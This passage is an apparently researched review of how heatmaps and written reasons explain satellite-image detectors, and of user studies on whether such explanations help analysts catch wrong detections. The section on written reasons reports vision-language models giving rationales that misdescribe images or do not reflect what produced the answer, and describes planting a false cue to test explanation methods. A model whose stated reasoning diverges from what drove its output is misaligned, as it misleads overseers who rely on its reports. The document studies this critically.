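6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

With *Z* as the number of cells in the grid, steps 4 and 5 are

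$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which is set to 0.

Removing the negative totals leaves only evidence for the class on the heatmap, so the operator can't see evidence against it. If the straight edge of a quay lowered the ship score, the quay would look the same as open water.

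The averaging in step 4 loses information when the image contains several objects. If a feature map's gradient is 1.0 at one airplane and 0.2 at another, both get the same averaged weight, although the feature mattered five times as much at the first. In one published example, Grad-CAM highlighted only one of five airplanes, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to this averaging.

Object detectors raise another problem, because an operator usually wants an explanation of a single detection. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) shows Grad-CAM applied to a common detector, YOLOv5, trained to find 20 types of object in aerial and satellite images. But when Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on the older YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), the heatmap for one detection highlighted all the similar objects in the picture, so an operator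 who clicked on one ship in a harbour could get a heatmap of every ship.

### How much detail a heatmap contains

If the last feature maps for a 512-pixel tile are 16 cells wide and 16 high, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 16 by 16 metres at half-metre resolution. A 12-metre lorry fits inside one cell. Because each cell has only one value, the heatmap can't show whether the cab, the load or the shadow mattered. A 37.5-metre Airbus A320 spans two or three cells, so the operator might be able to tell whether the nose or the tail mattered, but not whether an engine or a wing did.

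The software stretches 256 values over 262,144 pixels and blends neighbouring cells, so a single high cell appears on screen as a smooth glow that peaks at the cell's centre. A lorry in the corner of the cell could be 11 metres from the peak, and the operator might think the network had responded to the tarmac beside the lorry.

Each layer also uses neighbouring values, so part of a cell's value can come from outside the cell. In a Sentinel-2 image, which has 10-metre pixels, the cell would be 320 metres wide.

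An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in ResNets, a widely used family of networks, heatmaps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing classes. They also suggest multiplying the heatmap by a separate, fine-grained gradient map to show details such as the stripes on a cat. But in their example, the fine-grained map looks nearly the same for "cat" as for "dog", so readers can learn little from those details about why the network chose one over the other.

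### D-RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues designed D-RISE to explain a single bounding box. It extends *RISE* (2018), which hides random parts of an image to explain the label given to the whole image.

1. Create thousands of random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of hiding the image beneath it. The software enlarges the grid and shifts it by a random amount.
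2. Run the detector on each masked image.
3. Among all the boxes that the detector proposes for a masked image, find the one most similar to the original detection.
4. Use that similarity as the mask's weight, and add up the weighted masks.

For an original detection *t* and a proposed box *j*, the similarity is

$$s(t,j)=IoU(t,j)\times\cos(P_t,P_j)\times O_j$$

The first term measures how much the two boxes overlap, as in the harbour test. The second compares their class scores. The third is the detector's score for whether any object is present, which some detectors don't produce. Because the method multiplies the terms, a single low term makes the similarity low.

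Suppose one mask hides a ship's stern, and the best remaining box has terms of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, giving the mask a weight of 0.68. Another mask hides the bow, and the terms fall to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, for a weight of 0.12. Each mask's weight is added to every pixel it leaves visible, so over thousands of masks the bow accumulates a higher total than the stern. The weight also depends on the box's position. If the detector still found a ship with high confidence when the bow was hidden but drew a shorter box, the first term would fall.

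On a graphics processor of the time, D-RISE with 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for another detector. The average harbour scene in the first section has 327 tiles, so at 70 seconds a tile it would take more than six hours. Newer hardware is faster, but it would still make more sense to run D-RISE on a few doubtful candidates than on everything.

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) explains that random-masking methods estimate importance from a sample of masks, so two runs can give slightly different heatmaps. Petsiuk and colleagues also tried 30-by-30 grids, but the maps became more speckled because finer masks need a larger sample. On a 512-pixel tile, the cells of D-RISE's usual 16-by-16 mask are again 32 pixels wide, so its heatmaps aren't much sharper than Grad-CAM's.

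Unlike Grad-CAM, D-RISE can explain a box that the detector didn't output. Petsiuk and colleagues drew a box around a backpack that the detector had missed in an ordinary photograph, and the heatmap highlighted the straps. The network had apparently responded to the straps without detecting the backpack. An analyst who found a missed ship could use D-RISE to see whether the network had responded to any part of it, but the method can't help find the ship.

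### Why a heatmap on the object proves little

A heatmap is good evidence about a model only if it is known to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the model's output. A heatmap that is red on the aircraft and blue on the tarmac looks right but may not be faithful.

If a detector had learned to mark any concrete shaped like an aircraft stand, a faithful heatmap would highlight the concrete. This would look wrong to the operator but would expose the problem with the detector. An unfaithful heatmap might highlight an aircraft's wings because they have strong edges, which would look right to the operator and hide the problem.

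Real detectors use an object's surroundings to help find it. Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to everyday photographs and found that a detector used ski poles to find skis, and the tap above a sink to find the sink. A ship's wake could be a similar cue in a satellite image. Detections based on wakes could still be correct, since wakes usually have ships in front of them, but the detector would be likely to miss ships at anchor, which have no wake.

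Researchers commonly score heatmaps by how often their highest point lies on the object. D-RISE's highest point was inside the correct box for 97% of detections, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. Software could score about as well by colouring the middle of every correct box red, without calculating which pixels influenced the detection. Petsiuk and colleagues accept that such measures assume the model ignores the object's context.

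In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues argue that the position of the highlighted area describes the model and shouldn't count as a test of the heatmap. They consider this description useful only if the heatmap has passed other tests. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that correctly and incorrectly classified images can have similar heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights the object is therefore weak evidence that the detection is correct.

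*Explainable GeoAI* (2023) compares occlusion, class activation maps and integrated gradients on models that detect natural features in two datasets. It also compares what the models learned with the concepts people use to recognise the same features. This comparison can show whether a model's cues make sense to people, but when a heatmap looks strange, the model may be using strange cues or the heatmap may misrepresent the cues it uses.

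Most of the field has judged explanations by how they look. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 200 publications on explaining models in remote sensing. According to Klotz and colleagues' account of the review, only 16 of them (8%) measured the quality of their explanations with numerical metrics, while the vast majority judged it qualitatively.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

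One way to measure faithfulness is to delete the pixels the heatmap ranks highest and see how quickly the model's score falls. The reverse, called insertion, starts with an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on YOLOv3. On deletion, where lower is better, D-RISE scored 0.044 and Grad-CAM scored 0.076. On insertion, where higher is better, D-RISE scored 0.56 and Grad-CAM scored 0.41. D-RISE had an advantage because it calculates importance by hiding pixels, as the tests do. A heatmap of plain gradients did almost as well on deletion, at 0.046, although its highest point was on the object only about half the time. Deleting the right pixels may matter less in the deletion test than damaging the image.

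Masked images are unlike anything in the training data, and models can respond to them unpredictably. In one example from Klotz and colleagues, a model gave a half-metre-resolution image a score of 0.90 for agricultural land. When they covered part of the field with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99, so a heatmap based on that rectangle would show the covered part of the field as evidence against agriculture. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38.

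Repetition within an image can also make results misleading. If fields fill an image, any remaining corner is enough to identify them. In another agricultural image, Klotz and colleagues deleted the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked most important, and the score stayed at 0.98. It fell to 0.64 after 50% and to 0.31 after 90%. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the score was still 0.72 after 90%. The gap between 0.31 and 0.72 suggests that the heatmap did contain information about the model, but a test that stopped at 10% would have detected almost none.

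Black is a poor replacement colour for many satellite bands, because some near-infrared radiation is always present and a zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image. In a gas-enhancement map, however, zero means no extra gas, which is normal for most of a scene. Replacing a suspected plume with zeros in that map would therefore be a fairly natural test of a methane detector, although the colour bands would need a different replacement.

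### Randomising the model's weights

A heatmap that explains a trained model should change if someone replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used methods produced maps that depended neither on the weights nor on the training data. Such maps can still look convincing because they trace edges in the image, much as an edge-detection filter does.

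When Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the weights of their detector, D-RISE's heatmaps became unintelligible, so D-RISE passed the test. But any method that works only from the model's outputs, as D-RISE and occlusion do, should pass almost automatically, since random weights change the outputs. The test is better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

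Later work found weaknesses in the test. Klotz and colleagues used a 2024 revision that measures how much more complex a heatmap becomes when the weights are random. On their half-metre images, occlusion scored 0.34 and a map of random numbers scored 0.36, even though occlusion depends on the weights. Occlusion's large patches probably keep the map smooth whatever the weights are, so the pattern can change completely without becoming more complex.

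### Planting a false cue

If researchers teach a model to rely on something irrelevant, they know what a faithful heatmap should highlight. Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at a top corner of the bounding box around every fire hydrant and stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs. On unaltered photographs, the detector's average precision was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs. Precision for other classes was unaffected. The detector had learned to use the dot but could still find most hydrants without it.

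They then moved the dot. In one photograph, the detector marked a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. This result is convincing because the dot was the only thing there related to hydrants. In another photograph, the detector called a real hydrant a bottle. In a caption, the paper attributes this error to the dot, but in the text it attributes it to the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top. Knowing that a model has learned a false cue doesn't show whether the cue caused a particular error.

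The dot was also an easy cue to highlight, because it was small, bright and always near the object. Success with dots doesn't show that a method would reveal a cue spread across the whole image. For example, a methane detector might learn that leaks are common in scenes with pale desert soil. Because the soil covers the whole image, a faithful heatmap would have no particular place to highlight, and an operator could mistake its even colour for a lack of explanation.

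Heatmaps have also exposed false cues that nobody planted. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a study in which Lapuschkin and colleagues compared and grouped heatmaps from a whole dataset and discovered that a model relied on a watermark in some of its training photographs. An operator looking at a single candidate detection can't make that comparison.

### Which tests are reliable for satellite scenes?

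Klotz and colleagues ran the broadest check of these tests for satellite imagery. They studied scene classifiers, which label the land cover in a whole image instead of marking objects. Their three datasets were BigEarthNet, with 10-metre Sentinel-2 images of Europe; DeepGlobe, with half-metre colour images of Thailand, Indonesia and India; and Five Billion Pixels, with 4-metre images of China.

They compared five ways of making heatmaps: occlusion, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. LRP and DeepLIFT pass shares of the output back through the network layer by layer. A map of random numbers served as the baseline.

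No one knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so the researchers tested the metrics by adding noise to the images or to the models. A reliable metric should give similar scores and rankings when the noise is too slight to change the predicted class, and different ones when the noise does change it. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each metric. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three datasets, and higher is better.

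| Metric | A heatmap scores well if | Metric's reliability | Five methods | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | slight noise never changes it much | 0.79 | 0.34–1.00 | 0.61 |
| Average sensitivity | slight noise changes it little on average | 0.68 | 0.45–0.77 | 0.85 |
| Parameter randomisation | random weights make it more complex | 0.68 | 0.22–0.61 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | a few pixels hold most of the importance | 0.63 | 0.25–0.58 | 0.01 |
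| Random logit | it differs from the heatmap for another class | 0.60 | 0.25–0.78 | 0.97 |
| Iterative removal of features | removing highlighted segments lowers the model's score | 0.60 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sparseness | importance is very uneven | 0.57 | 0.39–0.67 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness estimate | importance matches the fall in score after removal | 0.56 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.40 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | highlighted pixels fill the labelled area | 0.52 | 0.44–0.47 | 0.40 |
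| Top-K intersection | the highest-ranked pixels lie in the labelled area | 0.51 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.50 |

The two least reliable metrics compare the heatmap with a map of the labelled area. If an entire image is labelled as forest, any heatmap gets a perfect score. Heatmaps made of random numbers scored nearly as well as real ones on both metrics.

Sparseness has the opposite problem with large areas, and can give a low score to a heatmap that correctly highlights most of one. For an image labelled as forest, an occlusion map that highlighted nearly all the trees scored only 0.08, while an LRP map that highlighted one small patch scored 0.47. The metric was made for photographs in which a few distinctive parts identify an object.

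The faithfulness metrics have the same problems as the deletion tests described above, unnatural images and repeated evidence. Klotz and colleagues reduced both. The reliability of iterative removal was 0.58 when they removed the most important pixels first and used a uniform replacement. It rose to 0.75 when they removed the least important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour.

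Klotz and colleagues recommend the metrics in the robustness and randomisation groups, which include average sensitivity and random logit, but they caution that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. Both average sensitivity and random logit gave the random map a better average score than any real method. A random map barely changes on average when the image does, and it differs between classes because every random map is different. The less reliable faithfulness metrics ranked the random map below all five real methods on every dataset, which is the least a test of explanations should do.

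Overall, they recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point, partly because it is fast. It took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 2 seconds for occlusion and 29 for LIME. Its good stability scores may be partly due to its coarse heatmaps. The ResNets they used normally shrink an image by a factor of 32, which would reduce a 120-pixel image to a grid of about 4 by 4, leaving only about 16 values for noise to affect.

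Ships and aircraft are compact, so some of the problems with forests and fields wouldn't apply to them. Metrics that use labelled areas might work better, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid and its difficulty with multiple objects would matter more. The ranking of methods may therefore differ for detectors.

### Nine heatmaps of one vehicle

Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested heatmaps on radar images that each showed one of ten types of military vehicle. The task was again classification, not detection, because every image already contained a vehicle. Six networks trained on simulated images correctly named 87% to 94% of the vehicles in real images. The researchers then applied nine heatmap methods to each network, producing 54 heatmaps per image.

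The results depended heavily on the combination of heatmap method and network. Heatmaps from deconvolution seemed faithful for only two of the six networks, while those from feature ablation, which hides small squares of the image, seemed faithful for all six. Here too, the test hid pixels, which favours methods that do the same. Heatmaps of plain gradients were concise but scored low on faithfulness for every network.

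For one type of lorry and one network, all nine methods highlighted the same spot at the tip of the vehicle. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single heatmap, but weaker than nine independent results would be, because related methods tended to produce similar maps.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the networks used the vehicle or its radar shadow, which can reveal the vehicle's shape. The heatmaps were clearly concentrated on the vehicle in VGG16, the largest network, but less clearly in the much smaller MnasNet.

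But many of the methods measure importance by comparing the image with a black one. A radar shadow is already black, so replacing it with black changes nothing, and the method gives it no importance even if the network depends on it. Bauer and colleagues point this out and suggest three methods that don't use a black image. However, one of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so it would also give the shadow almost no importance unless preprocessing shifts black away from zero. An analyst who saw a blue shadow in such a heatmap could wrongly conclude that the network had ignored it.

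### Written reasons

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can also explain their answers. An explanation can name a detail that a coarse heatmap can't isolate, such as the shape of a shadow. But it may misdescribe the image, or it may name a feature that is present but didn't affect the answer.

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether a model's written reasons for a detection in satellite imagery reflect what led to it. The closest studies test models that answer questions about satellite and aerial images.

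False statements seem to be common. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, show a model describing a swing-like structure that wasn't there, overlooking vehicles heading into a car park and getting the colour of a basketball court wrong. Of about 20,000 responses they generated for training, 13,250 had a wrong answer or contained a statement that a checking model flagged as false. Because this count includes wrong answers, it isn't an error rate for the reasons alone. The checking model could also be mistaken, as it had learned from the judgments of three larger models.

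When an answer was right but the reasons were flagged, Liu and colleagues had the model rewrite the reasons and keep the answer. Training on these corrections should make the reasons describe the ground more accurately, but it also gives the model practice at finding acceptable reasons for an answer it has already chosen. Liu and colleagues use "faithful" to mean faithful to the image, not to the process that produced the answer.

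*GeoReason* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that process. In one example, a model wrote that a car park was nearly full, then chose the correct answer, "sparsely used". An operator who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the model, and one who saw only the reasoning would have been misled.

One training method has a model answer a multiple-choice question, then answer it again with the same written reasons but the options shuffled. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model probably relied on the position of the option, and the training penalises it. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 36% with ordinary training to 44% with this addition.

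A consistent answer doesn't show that the model used its reasons, however, because it was given the image again and could have based its second answer on the car park alone. A more direct test would be to edit the reasons, for example by changing "two or three vehicles" to "hundreds of vehicles", and see whether the answer changed. Li and colleagues also report mainly accuracy figures, which don't measure how often the answers followed from the reasons.

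Other studies use models to grade the written reasons. *Geospatial Chain of Thought Reasoning for Enhanced Visual Question Answering* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether the reasons are logical, complete and consistent with the image. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which isn't specific to satellite images, turns the reasons into questions and has a model answer them from the image. Either method might catch an invented wake behind a ship, but a grading model that makes the same visual mistakes as the model that wrote the reasons will approve false ones. Neither method tests whether the wake affected the answer.

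Fluent reasoning also doesn't show that a model used the steps it gives, because developers train models on examples of good reasoning, and a model can learn the style of those examples without using the steps. *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2025) generates such examples from labelled data, so that each step refers to visible evidence, and acknowledges that the examples may carry stylistic biases from the software that wrote them.

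Heatmaps can also be paired with written reasons. *VIGOR* (2026) tests whether a model's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of an image as it processes each word, falls on the part that the word describes. The paper warns that attention isn't a complete causal explanation, and that results from its 1,000 general images may not apply to remote sensing.

An analyst can still use a model's written reasons as a list of things to check. If the reasons given for a ship detection include a wake and a raised bridge, the analyst can look for both in the image. Finding them is evidence that the ship is real, whether or not they contributed to the detection.

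## Whether explanations help people catch wrong detections

Analysts usually consult a heatmap or a model's written reasons to decide whether to believe a detection. Even an explanation that accurately reflects how the model reached its result may not help, because a network can respond the same way to a streak of methane and a streak of limestone. Only tests on people can show whether explanations help, and the results depend on what the researchers measure.

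| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate how clear or useful the explanation is | People can like an explanation that tells them nothing |
| Trust | People rate their trust, or researchers count how often they agree with the model | Trust does harm when the model is wrong |
| Predicting the model | People guess what the model will output | Someone can know that a detector will mark a rock as a ship and still mistake the rock for a ship |
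| Catching errors | Researchers count the wrong outputs that people reject and the right ones they accept | People might have done as well without the explanation, so the test needs a comparison group |

The only direct evidence that an explanation helps people verify detections is that they catch more errors when they have it. Researchers also have to count how often people accept correct detections, because someone who rejects every detection catches every error. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test explanations on real decisions and usually ask people for their opinions or have them predict the AI's output instead.

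Overall accuracy can also rise while operators catch fewer false detections. Suppose a detector flags 100 objects, of which 90 are real. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the real objects and reject 5 of the 10 false ones, so they get 85 right. With explanations, they accept 89 real objects but reject only 1 false one, so they get 90 right. Their accuracy rises because they agree more often with a detector that is usually right.

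*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, reports that earlier studies saw improvements from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best human-AI team. In that situation, people can improve their score just by agreeing with the AI more often, so the improvements may have come from increased agreement.

### Liking a heatmap and understanding the model

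*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose heatmaps mostly trace edges. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw only one kind of heatmap. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one kind of object, with heatmaps, and estimated what percentage of such photographs a network would classify correctly. They also judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

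| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the network, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in the estimated percentage | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which it did best, of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The differences in satisfaction and trust were not significant. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than LIME or guided backpropagation, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical metrics, so someone choosing by those metrics would have picked a method that helped users less.

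The mismatch may be even larger than the table shows. Kares and colleagues count low sparseness as good, but Klotz and colleagues counted high sparseness as good in their tests on satellite images. If both teams used the same scale, guided backpropagation would be best on five of the seven metrics.

None of the heatmaps helped much. Participants got 37% to 40% of predictions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet after the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% had agreed that they understood how to use heatmaps to evaluate a classifier. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that even Grad-CAM was better than no heatmap. Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from the display, since its colours lay over the photograph, while guided backpropagation's lines appeared without it.

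*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared participants with and without heatmaps. The 64 participants predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they could study 12 similar examples, some of which the network had got wrong. Those who saw heatmaps on the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference amounts to less than one photograph out of 14 and was only just statistically significant.

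The heatmaps did make people notice the highlighted features, which could help an analyst indirectly. An analyst who has learned that a ship detector responds to white water will look harder at candidates near reefs, but still has to decide whether each one is a ship.

### Guessing ages with good and bad heatmaps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some worked alone, some saw a neural network's guess, and others saw the guess with a heatmap.

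The good heatmaps came from the same network as the guess and mostly highlighted the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. The spurious ones came from a second network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age, and they often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random ones highlighted arbitrary areas near the edge of the photograph. All the guesses shown to participants came from the first network, so the researchers could measure the effect of the heatmap alone.

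| Who made the guess | Average error, in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Network alone | 8.5 |
| Person who saw the network's guess | 8.4 |
| The same, with a good heatmap | 8.0 |
| The same, with a spurious heatmap | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Person who saw the guess of "Pat", the same network with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

The network's guesses made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap of any kind made no significant further difference. Giving the network a name and a picture worked just as well as adding a heatmap. An experiment this large would probably have detected an effect of one year, so any benefit from good heatmaps is likely smaller than that.

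Chu and colleagues found that heatmaps, even bad ones, didn't significantly change people's trust in a network's age guesses. They measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. People rated the good heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 for being easy to understand and seeming reasonable, and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the network seemed bad at finding faces but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right.

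That decision was sensible because the guesses did come from the better network. The experiment therefore shows that people tolerate bad heatmaps, but it doesn't test whether a bad heatmap would help them recognize a bad network.

The study comes closest to measuring error-catching in a subset of cases where the human guess was better than average and the network's was worse. In these cases, people who saw the network's guess did significantly worse than people who worked alone, even with a good heatmap. Of the three displays with the lowest overall error, only the one that showed the network's guess as a range, such as 27 to 35, did not make people significantly worse in these cases. The differences among the three were not significant, but a range at least shows people when the guess is uncertain.

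### Finding more images, more slowly

Vasu, Hu and colleagues report in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* that heatmaps did help. They asked 476 online workers to find everyday objects, such as forks and clocks, in about 123,000 photographs. The software suggested photographs, the worker marked each one as right or wrong, and the software used the marks to improve its next suggestions. Each worker searched once with heatmaps and once without. The heatmaps showed which part of a suggested photograph resembled the object in the original query.

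For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, workers found 6.5% more images with heatmaps, an average of 18.9 instead of 17.7. Vasu and colleagues call this an increase in accuracy, but the figure is a count of images found. Searching with heatmaps also took longer, 589 seconds instead of 441, so workers found about 1.9 images a minute instead of 2.4. For objects in less cluttered scenes, heatmaps didn't increase the number found but still made the search about 30% longer.

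Even the 6.5% gain is uncertain. If heatmaps had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. A pilot test gave the researchers some reason to expect a benefit in cluttered scenes, but they used a looser threshold for significance than most studies do.

The result is of limited use for judging satellite displays, because anyone can see whether a photograph contains a fork. If the heatmaps helped, it was probably by showing workers what the software had responded to, so they could give it better feedback. The researchers didn't measure how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

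The workers' opinions were also hard to interpret. Of the workers, 83% agreed that the heatmaps helped them understand how the system "thinks". If they did the task again, 58% agreed that they would prefer to have heatmaps, and 60% agreed that they would prefer not to have them.

### Drones that explain their mistakes

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) concludes that explanations made automation bias worse. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five 90-second recordings of simulated search missions with several drones, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display gave the reason, for example that it was flying lower and slower because of mist.

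In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Online workers who watched the video got an average of 23% of the mission's details right, such as what caused the drone's behaviour and whether that behaviour was justified. In another video, a drone correctly reported mist, and workers got 62.5% of the details right. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed the object was a person.

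However, every video included an explanation. Showing that explanations made people more gullible would have required a group that watched a drone make the same mistake without explaining it. The two videos also showed different events, a person in one and mist in the other, so the gap between 23% and 62.5% can't be attributed entirely to the drone's mistake.

Another possible cause, suggested by the participants' comments, is that many people tried to check the drone's detection but could not see well enough. Of the online workers who watched the video with the false person, 81% said that they had checked the drone's camera feed or wanted to. That video also drew 10 of the 15 complaints that objects on the feed were hard to recognise.

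A better comparison is between two videos that both included a real person and a false report of mist, one with short explanations and the other with detailed ones. With short explanations, 64% of the online workers understood both drones' actions, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Only about 16 workers watched each video on average, so the difference could be due to chance. It is plausible that long explanations distract people who have only seconds to react, but a methane analyst has more time.

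### Who accepts wrong advice

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for reasons why some studies find automation bias and others don't. They count nine studies that found it and four that didn't. (Their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the numbers are approximate.)

Five of the ten studies that found automation bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and no special knowledge of it. Two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The other three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that suited them.

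This makes sense because online workers are paid by the task and earn more if they accept the AI's advice without checking it. The pattern also suggests that satellite analysts may do better than the participants in most experiments. But it comes from about a dozen studies that differ in many other ways, and many of the ones that found automation bias involved predicting the future, which is harder than deciding whether something is in an image. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that searching through images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

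Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for. None of the five heatmap and drone experiments described above included satellite analysts as participants.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Explanations often fail, the paper argues, because most of them instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

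In their main example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. To check a bare "yes", a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person catches the AI's mistakes quickly and has to solve only the mazes where the drawn route fails. The two can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

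Fok and Weld consider how faithfully an explanation reflects the AI's calculations largely irrelevant to individual decisions. An AI could draw a correct route by luck, and the route would still be useful because a person could verify it. A perfectly faithful account of the AI's calculations, however, might not help anyone check the answer.

Across 29 tasks from earlier studies, explanations let people check the AI's answer in only five, and in all five the human-AI team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

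There are two reasons to be cautious about this match, which looks almost too good. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and their judgments would be more convincing if they had made them without knowing the results. They also counted a study as a success only if people using the explanations were more accurate than the AI alone. If an AI is right 95% of the time and an explanation raises people's accuracy from 85% to 92%, the study counts as a failure, even though the explanation may have helped people catch errors.

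Few of the tasks resemble satellite work. Two used heatmaps to explain image classification, and neither produced a team that outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The task closest in subject was predicting forest cover, but its explanations ranked input variables by importance instead of marking parts of an image.

### A ship, a plume and a radar return

A box around a ship in a sharp photograph is easy to check, much like the route through the maze. Finding the ship among 290 million pixels is hard, but once the detector has marked it, the analyst can see the hull, deck and shadow. A heatmap that highlights the hull adds almost nothing, because the box already shows where to look and the analyst can check for a ship without knowing which pixels raised the score.

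The maze also illustrates why people in the letter experiments caught false boxes more easily than missed targets. If the AI draws a route through a wall, the person can see that the route is wrong but not whether a correct one exists.

A faint methane plume is harder to check. The analyst sees a streak on the gas-enhancement map and needs to know whether it was caused by methane or by the ground, such as a patch of limestone. A heatmap would probably highlight the streak in either case, because the network receives that map as input. The heatmap could therefore accurately show what the network relied on and still not help the analyst tell the two apart.

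The more a heatmap differs between real and false detections, the more it helps. Take the 940 methane alerts in the first section, of which 156 were real and 784 false. Suppose the heatmap sits neatly on the streak, and so looks convincing, for 95% of the real plumes and 90% of the false ones. About 148 real alerts and 706 false ones would then have a convincing heatmap, so an alert with one would have a 17% chance of being real, about the same as without the heatmap. If only 30% of the false alerts had a convincing heatmap, the chance would rise to 39%. None of the user studies above measured these percentages for satellite detections.

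The streak's spectrum, earlier passes and wind data would help the analyst more, and a display could present these as its explanation. For example, it could show that the streak has appeared in the same place, with the same shape, on six passes with different winds. The analyst can check this, and it is evidence about what is on the ground whether or not the network used it.

Radar returns can be just as ambiguous. A bright spot at sea may be a ship or a rock, and a heatmap centred on the spot doesn't show which. The analyst can check an image from the next pass, when a rock will still be there. Telling the two apart in a single image may take training, which the radar analysts in the eye-tracking study had.

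Written reasons can help analysts more than heatmaps do, but only if the analyst can check them. If the system cites a wake as evidence of a ship, the analyst can quickly look for it, but "the spectral pattern is consistent with methane" is useful only if the display also shows the spectrum.

### Apparent transparency

A display has apparent transparency if it makes users feel they understand the model without showing them how it reached its output. Critics of heatmaps worry that a plausible overlay has this effect and leads people to accept detections they should question.

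The experiments support the first part of that criticism. Nearly all of the graduates Kares and colleagues tested thought they knew how to use the heatmaps, but then predicted the network's behavior only a little better than chance. Most of the workers in the retrieval experiment said that heatmaps showed them how the system "thinks". In the age experiment, people rated even random heatmaps as fairly reasonable.

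The evidence that heatmaps make people accept more wrong answers is weaker. In the age experiment, even good heatmaps didn't significantly increase agreement with the network. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies found that explanations increased trust, compared with no explanation or a random one.

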